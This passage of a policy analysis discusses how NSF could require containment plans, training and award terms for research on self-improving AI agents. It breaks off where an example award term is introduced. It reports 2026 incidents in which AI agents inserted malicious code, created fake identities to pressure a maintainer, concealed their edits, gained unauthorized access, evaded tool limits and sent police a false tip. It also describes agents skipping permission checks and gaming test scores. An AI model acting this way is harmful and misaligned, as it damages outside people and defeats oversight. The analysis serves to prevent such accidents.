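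*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample of 300 statements from NeurIPS 2020 papers. Some identified a group that might suffer and explained how, while others were too general for anyone to act on. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the 2020 papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. The NeurIPS organisers had already replaced the statement in 2021 with a checklist, which includes a question on whether the paper discusses negative effects on society.

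If NSF followed section 10343 to the letter and did no more, the result would fall somewhere between the two.

| | Stanford's review | NeurIPS in 2020 | NSF under section 10343 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When researchers write the statement | Before the work | After the work | Before the work |
| Who reads it | A panel from several fields | The paper's reviewers | The proposal's reviewers and NSF staff |
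| Can a reader send it back? | Yes, repeatedly | Rarely | If the program officer asks for a change |
| What a poor statement costs | The money waits | Almost nothing | Up to the director |

The timing alone might explain much of the difference. The NeurIPS statements were due after the experiments were over, so a researcher who noticed a danger could only describe it, while Stanford's applicants could still change their plans. But Stanford also had the panel, the exchange and the money, so nobody can tell which factor was responsible. The toxicity project suggests that the exchange matters, because that team had found the risk on its own before the exchange but had settled for weak precautions.

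Neither case can show that a risk statement prevents accidents, because nobody counted accidents. Counting them at Stanford would not have helped much. If one AI project in 200 would cause a serious accident without any review (an invented figure), the chance of no accidents among 160 such projects would be about 45 percent, so a clean record would reveal very little about the panel's effect. Stanford also has no comparison group of similar projects that skipped the review.

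### Two statements for one project

Take the earlier example of the PI whose agent would run on a department cluster with internet access. A weak risk statement might read like this:

> Self-improving agents could behave in unexpected ways, and others could misuse them. We take these risks seriously. We will follow best practice in responsible AI, including sandboxing where appropriate, and we expect the benefits of this research to far outweigh the risks.

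This would probably satisfy section 10343, since it mentions a risk and a way to reduce it. It would fit almost any AI project, and a university could hardly break the promise, since "where appropriate" leaves everything to the PI. A useful statement has to be about this agent on these machines:

> The agent runs commands that nobody checks in advance, and each round changes what it can do. The most likely accident is that it gets into other machines on the cluster, finds a password and deletes someone's data. We will therefore run it on two machines off the cluster network. Their only outside connection is to our language model provider, through a relay that holds our access key and cuts off spending at $200 a day. If the agent tries any other address, the run stops, and our research engineer reads the log before anyone restarts it. Selecting for test scores may favour versions that skip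 permission checks. Every new version will attempt 20 hidden tasks in which the quickest solution breaks a rule, and we will delete any version that breaks a rule. The engineer will also read every change to code that handles permissions, logging or network access. We will miss faults that the hidden tasks do not cover. We will publish our results and the original agent. We will release evolved versions only after someone outside the project has tested them, and with the sandbox on by default. The budget includes the machines and a fifth of the engineer's time.

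The second version takes about half a page. A reviewer can disagree with it, for example by arguing that 20 tasks are too few. The plan also binds the university, as the rest of the proposal does. If an auditor later finds the agent running on the cluster, the university has departed from it.

Any user can turn off a sandbox that is merely on by default, so a panel like Stanford's would probably press the PI on that. Stanford HAI gave a similar example, in which researchers building a tool for doctors adopt the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" the doctors' judgement, and the panel wants to know how the software will put that principle into practice.

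NSF limits the project description to 15 pages, so half a page on containment leaves half a page less for the science. NSF could avoid this by asking for the risk statement in a separate document. One of its funding calls has already required a section called "Safety Plan".

A harder problem is that a candid PI may lose the grant. Admitting that an agent might delete other people's data gives reviewers a reason to prefer a competitor who wrote a vague statement. To protect honest applicants, NSF could withhold the statement from the reviewers who rate the science and have someone else read it after the program officer has chosen which projects to recommend. The law would allow this, since it requires the director to evaluate the statement but only to consider any relevant input from reviewers.

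## Funding calls that make safety part of the project

NSF can make applicants write about safety without waiting for Congress or a new PAPPG, because it can add sections and review criteria to a single funding call. In February 2023, it opened a call named Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call required a "Safety Plan", and NSF would not send a proposal to reviewers without one. The plan had to explain how safe the AI system would be in use, but NSF did not ask how the researchers would protect other people during the experiments.

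### What applicants had to write

A learning-enabled system is any system that uses machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a program that helps doctors diagnose patients. Developers usually test these systems on a fixed set of examples. In its 2023 call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF argued that such tests give limited assurance once a system meets conditions that nobody anticipated. It wanted methods that provide rigorous evidence of safety.

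NSF's list of undesirable behaviour included crashes, wrong predictions and less obvious failures such as "competently achieving unintended objectives". A self-improving agent that raises its score by skipping a permission check fits the last description, so research on preventing this would probably have been eligible.

Every proposal needed four sections with fixed headings. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of a PI who wants to show that each new version of an agent stays inside its own folder.

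| Heading | What NSF wanted | What the PI might write |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The parts that learn, and why they suit the system | A fixed language model, and the code around it that the agent rewrites |
| Rationale | A plain-language account of what "safe" means for the whole system, precise enough to prove or measure, and why it matters | Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 opens a file outside the folder |
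| Safety Plan | The assumptions about the surroundings under which the system is safe, and techniques for measuring how safe it is | The operating system enforces file permissions; a second program tries to provoke each version into breaking the rule |
| Validation | A plan to test those techniques by simulation, prototypes and work on actual systems | Run the agent for 80 rounds and compare the second program's verdicts with the logs |

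The demand for precision affects how much testing a laboratory must do. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent breaks a rule in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, a laboratory needs about 3,000 attempts without a violation, assuming that the attempts are independent and typical of real use. In the earlier risk statement, the PI promised to give every version 20 hidden tasks. If a version passes all 20, the laboratory can say with the same confidence only that the version breaks the rule less than about 14 percent of the time on tasks of that kind.

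NSF's rule was to return a proposal without review if it lacked any of the four sections. An administrator can apply that rule in a minute without knowing anything about AI. The rule alone doesn't screen out sections that are present but vague, so NSF also added the four sections to the review criteria, alongside intellectual merit and broader impacts. Reviewers therefore had to consider safety, which ordinary competitions don't require.

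NSF also refused to consider proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures. This was sensible, because a more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, so a PI can describe almost any improvement as a gain in safety. The exclusion would have ruled out a project like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which aimed to raise scores on programming tests. NSF excluded research on protecting systems from attackers too.

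### Where the money went

NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year. "Foundation" projects could get up to $800,000 over three years. "Synergy" projects could get up to $1.5 million over four years, but NSF would return any Synergy proposal that didn't include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more than it had planned. Most of them involved vehicles, robots or other physical systems. A team at the University of Virginia proposed to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, and to improve the software so it doesn't fail the same way again. Researchers at Princeton planned a supervisor program that watches a robot continuously and intervenes when necessary. Two projects were about generative AI. One,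 at Harvard, aimed to develop checks and fail-safes that keep systems like ChatGPT to their intended behaviour, and the other brought together researchers from the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois. NSF's summaries describe no project on agents that modify themselves, which is unsurprising for 2023.

NSF does not seem to have announced the second round in the same way, so the total is hard to establish. The research community site CPS-VO lists two of the awards. At Purdue, Tianyi Zhang is developing ways to test, debug and repair autonomous vehicle software in near-collisions. At Georgia Tech, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis is part of a joint project that combines machine learning methods that build a model of their surroundings with methods that don't. Both awards run from October 2024 to September 2027.

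It is too early to judge the results, because a four-year project from the first round would finish in about 2027. NSF said it would consider the programme a success if future developers could explain informally why their systems are safe to deploy and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. Even if that happens, it will be hard to tell how much these few grants contributed.

### A safe robot and a safe experiment

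*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes one of the first projects, in which Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania planned to work on a four-legged search-and-rescue robot in two phases. In the design phase, they would train the robot on problems they could foresee, including the worst cases they could imagine. In the deployment phase, the robot would encounter problems they had not foreseen, such as a patch of oil, and they would use the data from its mistakes to improve the next design.

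This method involves some failures. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni told Mallon, as long as the robot eventually succeeds. That is reasonable for a robot dog, because the laboratory pays for the broken ones. A self-improving agent that fails on a shared network might harm people outside the laboratory. An experiment can be dangerous to run even if it produces excellent evidence about the safety of a future product, and NSF's four sections covered only the evidence.

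The Safety Plan could have led a laboratory to contain its system by accident. Applicants had to list the assumptions under which their system is safe, and a PI might have listed "the agent cannot reach the internet". The laboratory would then have had to disconnect the agent for the validation to make sense. But NSF also wanted safety guarantees that hold in "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic) operating environments". A PI could therefore have argued for testing the agent on an open network because it will face one in use, and reviewers might have counted this in the proposal's favour. The requirement that larger projects experiment on an actual system supports the same argument.

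The award conditions added no safety requirements. Under "Special Award Conditions", NSF listed only an annual meeting of the funded investigators. Grantees also had to acknowledge the private partners in their publications and submit the normal project reports, but NSF did not ask them to report accidents. If a university's Safety Plan included an isolated network, that commitment would still have bound the university because the plan was part of the proposal.

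The other limit is that researchers choose which call to answer. The nine awards planned each year were fewer than one in a thousand of those NSF expected to make in fiscal year 2024, and the researchers who applied were presumably already among those most interested in safety. A PI who only wants an agent to score higher can apply to Future CoRe, NSF's main programme for computing research, which offers up to $1 million over up to four years. According to revision notes reproduced by Granted, a website about grants, NSF has removed that programme's own review criteria, award conditions and reporting requirements, so only the standard ones apply.

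### AI Forge

NSF has archived Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The nearest thing to a successor is AI Forge, a national security programme that NSF announced in June 2026 with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), working closely with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It supports university research on interpretability (understanding why an AI system behaves as it does), AI control (keeping a system acting as its operator intends) and robustness to attack.

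DARPA's research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), came partly out of a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence bodies. Several of the agenda's 15 challenges bear directly on self-improving agents. One is to design sandboxes on the assumption that the agent inside may be untrustworthy. In DARPA's example, the sandbox must prevent an "AI scientist" that starts to behave badly from doing physical or digital harm. Checking every action in advance would be too slow, so DARPA suggests that an agent might need approval only for high-stakes actions, with monitoring and statistical audits for the rest.

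Another challenge is to keep a verifiable record of where each part of an AI system came from, including which parts other AI systems wrote and what has changed since the last version. A laboratory supervisor reviewing an agent that rewrites its own code could use such a record to see which new versions had changed anything important. Under interpretability, DARPA also wants ways to evaluate AI systems that outperform human experts at scientific research.

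These are research topics, and the rules for researchers cover other matters. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, explains in its answers to applicants' questions in *About AI Forge* that only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, that every foreign participant needs separate paperwork, and that universities must meet a basic federal standard for protecting contract information. A team that needs its own secure computing environment has to explain why. The answers don't require a team that studies rogue agents to describe how it will contain them, though a competent team working on sandboxes would presumably use one.

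The programme is also small. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, described plans for several projects a year, each receiving $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year. The first funding cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million and allowed each university one application. That cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, and the company had not yet published a schedule for the next.

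A safety condition added to GC-1 would probably not reach the universities that win a project, because they sign a subcontract with Riverside Research, which administers the awards. The programme also expects them to release their work under a permissive open-source licence. That is ideal for a better sandbox, which any NSF grantee could then use, but less suitable for an agent built to escape from a sandbox.

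### Paying AI to do research

NSF is spending far more on AI systems that carry out research. In July 2025 it invited proposals for "programmable cloud laboratories", physical laboratories with instruments that outside users control by sending code. It encouraged applicants to include "self-driving" experiments, in which an AI system uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. In the call, *Test Bed* (2025), NSF set aside $100 million for up to six laboratories. It later announced $380 million for 20 teams.

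Such a laboratory might work on new catalysts, proteins or alloys. It is not necessarily a self-improving agent, but it raises similar questions about supervision, and its mistakes can involve real chemicals and microbes. NSF accordingly asked for more precautions than it had in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems:

- a section on how the laboratory will vet its users and their experiments, control access and handle research security;
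- protocols for monitoring how people use the facilities;
- detailed reports from each automated workflow, so that others can audit and reproduce it;
- biosafety and biosecurity measures that follow the federal policies on dual-use research and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential;
- an explanation, in every proposal, of how the applicant will balance innovation with safety, security and responsibility.

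NSF made its proposal preparation instructions an additional review criterion, so reviewers had to consider the section on access. This shows that, in an AI programme, the agency is willing to ask applicants about precautions during the work and to have reviewers judge the answers.

It focused mainly, though, on people who might misuse the laboratory. NSF did not ask applicants which experiments the AI could start without permission or how staff could stop it. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the NSF directorate responsible, said in the award announcement that researchers and students would be "alongside the automated systems at every step of the way". The call required staff who could help users during an experiment, but that requirement did not oblige anyone to approve the AI's next step. The only special award condition bars companies on two US government lists of Chinese military companies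 from taking part.

A 2025 Senate bill on a similar network similarly calls for a plan to build in cybersecurity, biosecurity and research security from the start, according to the copy on congress.wiki.

NSF can still ask these laboratories for more, because it funds them through cooperative agreements instead of ordinary grants and releases the money one year at a time, depending partly on progress against agreed measures. The funded teams and NSF staff settle the details of each stage together before the laboratories open to outside users at the end of the second year. Without a new general term, they could agree that a laboratory must demonstrate a working emergency stop, or provide a list of experiments that always need human approval, before it opens to those users.

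Two letters to researchers from 2026 contain less about safety. NSF's *Unleashing a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery through the Genesis Mission* invites proposals on AI for science, including work with autonomous laboratories, to support a government programme led by the Department of Energy. Applicants submit proposals through NSF's existing calls, so they face only the safety requirements of the call they choose.

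The other letter is about the protocols that let AI agents communicate with one another and with outside tools. NSF issued it on 20 February, according to *NSF Targets AI Agent Ecosystems With New Open-Source Funding Push* (Klein, 2026). In the letter, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent Ecosystems*, NSF promises "strong consideration" to proposals that address its priorities. One of the six is security, including identity checks, access control and records that auditors can follow from end to end, but an applicant can choose a different priority, such as making agents from different companies work together. Even an applicant who chooses security could design secure protocols and still run the test agents carelessly, because the security features are for the protocols that the project produces.

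| Programme | What the money is for | What applicants must write about safety | Special duties during the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023–24 | Evidence that AI systems are safe | Four sections on the system under study | Annual meeting |
| Programmable cloud laboratories, 2025 | Automated laboratories, some with AI in charge of experiments | User vetting, access control, research security, and the balance between innovation and safety | Exclusion of listed Chinese military companies; annual meeting |
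| Agent protocols letter, 2026 | Open standards for AI agents | Nothing compulsory in the letter | None in the letter |
| Genesis Mission letter, 2026 | AI for science | Whatever the chosen call requires | None in the letter |
| AI Forge, 2026 | Interpretability, AI control and robustness | No containment plan mentioned in the published answers | Basic information security; open-source release expected |

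A call for research on self-improving agents could take its compulsory headings and automatic return of non-compliant proposals from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and its questions about access and monitoring from the cloud laboratories programme. NSF would have to add a section on the experiment itself, covering what the agent can reach, who watches it and who can stop it. To cover researchers with no special interest in safety, NSF would also have to put this section into Future CoRe and apply it to any proposal with a self-modifying agent.

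### What private partners get for their money

As part of its work on the risks of advanced AI, Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a quarter of the programme's planned budget. Under the terms of the call, the private partners could observe the review process and see the proposals, the unattributed reviews and the panel summaries. They later received the annual and final reports. NSF chose the winners, and the partners' employees could not take part in any proposal. The partners therefore influenced the programme mainly before the competition, when they and NSF agreed on the purpose of the call.

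The Astera Institute, a science philanthropy, is also a partner in the cloud laboratories. It is contributing about $20 million and wants the laboratories to share their data and publish results quickly. Those are good aims for most science, but they could conflict with the programme's biosecurity measures if a laboratory produces something it ought to withhold.

A philanthropist worried about self-improving agents could offer to pay for containment. The money might buy isolated machines and part of an engineer's time for every project in a call, so that PIs would not have to cut their research budgets to pay for careful precautions. NSF seems receptive to such offers. In July 2026 it opened a competition for scientific datasets that AI systems can use and said it would consider philanthropic, private or non-profit partners, according to Boston University's *NSF Launches the AI Enabled Scientific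 Discovery Program* (2026). A partner would probably have more influence in a small call than in a large one, since Astera's $20 million is only about a twentieth of the money for the cloud laboratories.

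## Responsible-conduct training and what it can teach about AI agents

Unlike a funding call, NSF's training rule (Term 18 of GC-1) reaches people who would never apply to a safety programme, including the graduate students who run AI agents. NSF could use the rule to teach people to work safely with agents, but it has left the content of the training to universities, and there is little evidence that such courses change what people do.

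### What universities must do

Term 18 implements section 7009 of the America COMPETES Act, which Congress passed in 2007 to get universities to train the undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs on NSF projects. The training usually covers subjects such as plagiarism, authorship and the handling of data. NSF put the rule into effect in 2010. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 extended it to faculty and other senior staff, a change that NSF applied to new proposals from 31 July 2023. In the current version of the term, besides a plan for "appropriate training and oversight", NSF requires each university to:

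- include mentoring in the training, along with training for mentors, which the 2022 Act added;
- name at least one person to oversee compliance;
- verify that the people covered have had the training;
- pass these duties on to any partner that receives part of the grant.

The university also certifies that it has a plan each time it submits a proposal. NSF doesn't define "appropriate", set a number of hours or require a test. It reads a plan only if it asks for one. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) rule is much more prescriptive, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog.

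Term 18 applies only to universities. A non-profit laboratory that wins its own NSF grant to build AI agents therefore has no duty to provide training, but it would apparently have one if it did the same work in partnership with a university.

### How well universities complied

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Review of Institutions' Implementation of NSF's Responsible Conduct of Research Requirements* (2017) describes what 53 colleges and universities, contacted in 2013, had done about NSF's training rule. Five were community colleges with only education grants, which the rule didn't cover. Of the other 48, 11 (23 percent) had no training plan. Nine of those were small, but six of the 11 had held a total of 86 NSF awards over four years, so at least some had experience with NSF's rules. Presumably they had been certifying plans that did not exist.

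Eight of the 11 wrote a plan after the Inspector General's letter asked to see one. They seem to have neglected the rule without strongly objecting to it.

Having a training plan did not guarantee that the right people got trained. Eight of the 45 institutions that eventually had plans couldn't tell whether their students were receiving the training. At half of the institutions with data, people could start work before taking the training, and some worked for as long as a year without it. One graduate student plagiarised part of an NSF report before being trained. Most institutions also trained only the people NSF paid, though others in the same laboratory might be doing the same work. These gaps would matter more with AI agents, because a new student or a volunteer whom NSF doesn't pay can launch one on their first day.

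The content varied even more. At least one institution had people only read a government booklet, and at least one counted ordinary laboratory safety or computer security training as responsible-conduct training. The Inspector General doubted that such approaches taught people enough but had no basis for calling them violations, since NSF had never set a standard. About 73 percent of the institutions let people complete all or most of the training online. People who had taken only online courses complained that the advice was basic or irrelevant to their research, and that they had no chance to discuss cases. Yet when one university let people choose between online and classroom training, only 5 percent chose the classroom.

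These figures predate the faculty requirement. Only 15 percent of the plans included faculty at the time, although faculty and other PIs made up 67 of the 70 people NSF found to have plagiarised between fiscal years 2012 and 2016.

There is little later evidence. The Inspector General's report cites a survey by Phillips and colleagues of training at 91 universities, almost 80 percent of which accepted online courses alone. Lab Manager's *Study Finds Most Universities Lack Best Practices in NSF-Mandated Research Integrity Plans* seems to describe the same survey. In it, a West Virginia University researcher argues that treating research integrity as a compliance matter lets institutions do a poor job, which the researcher considers worse than doing nothing. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF Award Recipient Compliance with NSF's Harassment Terms and Conditions* (2025) covered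 100 recipients, but it dealt with harassment.

### Whether training changes what people do

Researchers who evaluate these courses usually measure knowledge, attitudes, decisions about ethical problems, or self-reported behaviour. *Assessment of research ethics education offerings of pharmacy master programs* cites a survey at several US institutions in which courses improved knowledge more than skills or attitudes. Someone who scores well on a quiz about passwords can still leave a password in a file that an AI agent can read.

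Antes et al. and Watts et al. have each pooled earlier studies of integrity training, but the results are hard to interpret because courses have different aims and evaluators measure different things. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* therefore repeats Kalichman's conclusion that nobody knows whether such training works. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* reports that most studies find effects that are "modest at best", though recent reviews suggest that courses are improving. Many of the underlying studies also omit essential information about their methods.

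Training can even do harm. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports on an intervention that didn't work and seemed, if anything, to encourage researchers to rationalise what they did. Some earlier studies found that training made people overconfident in their ability to handle problems, which would be bad in someone about to run an AI agent unattended.

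Measuring conduct directly would take a very large study, because serious lapses are rare. Suppose one untrained researcher in 100 causes a serious accident with an agent, and training halves that rate (both figures are invented). An evaluator would need about 4,700 trained and 4,700 untrained researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Narrow, practical training seems to work better than general ethics training. The Inspector General's report cites a 2016 Cochrane review by Marusic and colleagues, in which training on plagiarism appeared to be more effective than training on research integrity as a whole. The Inspector General suggests this may be because the rules on quoting and citing are formulaic and software can find copied text. Containing an agent is similar in both respects, since "keep passwords out of the agent's folder" is a simple rule and a program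 can check whether anyone has broken it.

### How new subjects get in

Congress has already added research security, meaning protection against foreign interference and theft, to the required subjects in responsible-conduct training, according to NSF slides on the CHIPS and Science Act.

NSF itself has since proposed more subjects for the training. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the June draft of the GFA adds research security, export controls and disclosure. R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds* lists two more, federal reporting requirements and the reporting of misconduct.

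The revised October draft probably keeps these additions, but the evidence is indirect. In its *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), FASEB thanks NSF for a long list of changes since June, none of them about training. FASEB had asked for most of those changes, however, so it might not have mentioned a cut to the training. Research security is the new subject most likely to stay because it already has a basis in the 2022 Act.

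NSF could add "safe operation of autonomous AI agents" to the same list once it has a reason to, since the GFA is still a draft. But a university might then meet the requirement with one slide at the end of an online course. The Inspector General suggested in 2017 that NSF publish minimum standards, which could differ by discipline or career stage. NSF could require each person to build and test a sandbox before running an agent for the first time, and exempt chemists and economists who don't use agents.

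A university would have to know who runs agents to apply such a standard. NSF had already indicated in its FAQ that universities should use a risk assessment to decide which students and postdocs need training, but the Inspector General found that no institution had done so.

### Research misconduct with AI tools

Responsible-conduct training mostly teaches people how to avoid research misconduct, which NSF defines as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. In December 2025 NSF extended the definition to misconduct that a researcher commits through other people, entities or tools, "including artificial intelligence (AI)-based tools". The definition applies to proposing, performing and reporting NSF-funded research and to reviewing proposals.

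The new wording doesn't cover damage caused by an agent, because fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are all forms of research dishonesty. A PI whose agent wipes a stranger's server could still report the accident truthfully. A finding of misconduct under NSF's regulations also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The table shows how the definition would probably apply to some invented cases.

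| What happens | Research misconduct? |
|---|---|
| A PI has a chatbot invent missing measurements | Yes, fabrication |
| An agent fakes its own test log, and the PI knowingly publishes the score | Yes, falsification |
| An agent fakes its own test log, and the PI publishes the score without noticing | Only if the failure to check was reckless |
| An agent copies another team's code, and the PI knowingly publishes it as original work | Yes, plagiarism |
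| An agent escapes its sandbox and deletes a neighbouring laboratory's files | No |

The definition also affects what universities must report to NSF. Under Term 1 of GC-1, a university must notify NSF when it concludes that a misconduct allegation has substance and needs an investigation. It must also report significant administrative or financial problems with the award. If an agent ran up an enormous cloud-computing bill on the grant, that might count as a financial problem, but damage to outsiders could fall outside this term, as it could fall outside Term 14.

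Extending NSF's definition of misconduct to cover careless work with AI agents would probably backfire. A misconduct finding can damage a career, so researchers would have a strong reason to hide accidents that others could learn from. A separate duty to report accidents, without any accusation of misconduct, would work better.

NSF is also funding a project to identify questionable research practices with generative AI and to develop related training for graduate students and early-career researchers. The project is mainly about how scientists use AI in their research and publications, so the training is unlikely to cover how to isolate an AI agent.

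### A two-hour module on running agents

A useful module would be mostly practical. One possible timetable is below.

| Minutes | What people do |
|---|---|
| 15 | List everything their own agent can reach, including files, passwords, other machines and anything that costs money |
| 30 | Build a sandbox for a harmless practice agent, which then tries to open an outside web page and find a planted password |
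| 25 | Read ten changes that an agent made to its own code, and find the one that switches off a permission check |
| 25 | Work out from the logs why an agent's test score doubled overnight (it downloaded the answers) |
| 15 | Stop a running agent, cancel its passwords, save the logs and write a short accident report |
| 10 | Decide which versions of an agent to publish, and with what warnings |

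The second exercise matters most because a computer can mark it by checking whether the practice agent reaches the web page. Anyone whose sandbox leaks can try again. Unlike a multiple-choice quiz, the exercise tests whether a person can sandbox an agent, though it can't show whether they will take the same care under a conference deadline.

The module would teach people to avoid known mistakes, which will probably cause many accidents. It would help less with shortcuts that build up over many generations of an agent, because finding one bad change among ten in a classroom is easier than finding one among thousands of lines that no human wrote. Some people would also leave with more confidence than two hours of practice justifies.

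A training module on AI agents would also not supply isolated machines or time to read an agent's changes. A graduate student who learns that the laboratory's set-up is unsafe still needs the PI to pay for a better one, though PIs now have to take responsible-conduct training too, and the module could be part of it. If a trained researcher ran an agent on an open network, the university would still have complied with Term 18 as long as it had provided and verified the training. Running the agent that way would violate the grant only if the proposal or a special condition ruled it out.

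A university could make the training more effective by requiring people to pass the sandbox exercise before they get an account for running agents on the campus cluster. This would prevent people from starting work on the cluster before their training, and it would also cover students and visitors whom NSF doesn't pay. It wouldn't stop anyone from running an agent on a laptop or a rented cloud machine. *Testing an active intervention* ends with a similar suggestion, that changing research environments may do more than trying to reform individuals. A university can introduce this kind of check now, without a new NSF rule.

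## Writing a safety condition for self-improving agent research

NSF could oblige a university to contain its AI agents only by writing that duty into the award. It already has award terms on dangerous biology research, fieldwork, harassment and leaks of personal data. These terms differ in what triggers them, who approves the work and how soon the university must report problems, so they offer several models for a term on agents.

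### Existing terms as models

The table compares six terms from the July 2026 edition of NSF's GC-1.

| Term | Trigger | Who approves | What the university reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41, dual-use biology | Research that may fall under two federal policies on dangerous biology | A standing committee at the university, and NSF in rare cases | Nothing under the term itself, though the policies may add duties | None in the term |
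| 38, synthetic DNA | Research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids | Set by guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Set by the NIH guidelines | Set by the NIH guidelines |
| 17, off-campus research | Collecting data or samples away from campus | Nobody outside the university | Nothing, but NSF can ask to see the plan | None |
| 49, harassment | A finding against a PI, or administrative action such as leave | Nobody | The finding or action, and the reasons | Ten business days |
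| 14, project reports | A development that affects the project's milestones or objectives | Nobody | The problem and the plan to correct it | No number of days |
| 48, personal data | A leak of personal data | Nobody | The leak | On learning of it |

Term 41 is the only one of the six under which NSF refuses to fund some work. NSF will not consider gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, on the pathogens and toxins that its dual-use policy covers. It also will not fund work with enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning germs that researchers have made more dangerous, unless the benefits to society "far outweigh the risks". In those rare cases, the award's special conditions require the university to write a plan to reduce the risk, get it approved by its own review committee and NSF, and keep the records for three years after the project ends.

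A grant condition on AI agents could copy the rules for pathogen and toxin research by increasing the burden as the danger rises. The trigger for those rules is harder to copy because it depends on federal lists of named pathogens and toxins. A university can check whether a microbe is on a list, but a list of dangerous AI agents would be out of date as soon as one of them modified itself.

In Term 38, which is two sentences long, the university agrees to follow the NIH guidelines, including later revisions, so NSF doesn't have to amend the term when the science changes. Term 41 instead cites two policies by date, 2014 and 2017, and its wording may soon be obsolete. Cobb reported that in the June draft of the GFA, NSF replaced "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function" to match an executive order on biological research. The University of Michigan (2026) described the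 new requirements as focused on infectious agents and toxins. GC-1 still had the old wording when NSF reissued it five weeks later. An AI term that borrowed its definitions from Term 41 could therefore lose them when NSF next revises its rules on biology.

Term 17 is the model that takes the least work. Before a team leaves for fieldwork, the university must have a plan for dealing with abuse and harassment, and must give it to everyone on the trip. NSF sees the plan only if it asks. The university should also consider weak points in communication, such as a single person controlling the only satellite phone. An AI laboratory has a similar weak point if only one person knows how to shut the agent down. The drawback is that nobody outside the university checks that the plan exists. NSF handles its required training plans the same way, and some universities never wrote them.

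Term 49 sets a firm ten-day deadline, but the ten days start only when the university makes a formal finding or acts against the PI, which may be long after the harassment. The delay protects an accused person while the university investigates. When a program damages a stranger's computer, there may be nobody to accuse, so NSF could count the days from when someone discovers the damage.

### Agent accidents in 2026

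Several organisations disclosed accidents with AI agents in 2026. None of those described here involved an NSF grant or an agent rewriting itself, but they show what capable agents can do when a barrier is missing.

In the most serious case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took action against real people and organisations.

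In the worst run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

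According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. That rate is probably much higher than a university should expect, because the testers had removed the usual filters and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

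Anthropic had accidents in its own testing too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

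In October the company disclosed a milder set of cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
- got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool that fetches web pages.

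Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip through a form on their website. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), nobody at the company or the police department noticed until Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

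### Whether Term 14 would catch an accident

If these accidents had happened in NSF-funded projects, Term 14 would not have covered the false murder tip, because the term is tied to a project's milestones and objectives and the tip was one web task among many.

The AISI case probably would have qualified for reporting under Term 14, but only because AISI stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to its most capable models, which would delay almost any project. A laboratory that carried on with its work would have had no delay to report, so the term puts a greater reporting burden on careful laboratories than on careless ones.

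The online form for these reports is named "Significant Changes, Delays or Events of Unusual Interest", and a false tip in a murder case surely fits the last category. A PI could use the form voluntarily, but the duty to report is tied to the project's progress.

### An illustrative term

The text below is an example of a possible term. NSF has not proposed or adopted it, and would need legal authority to impose it.

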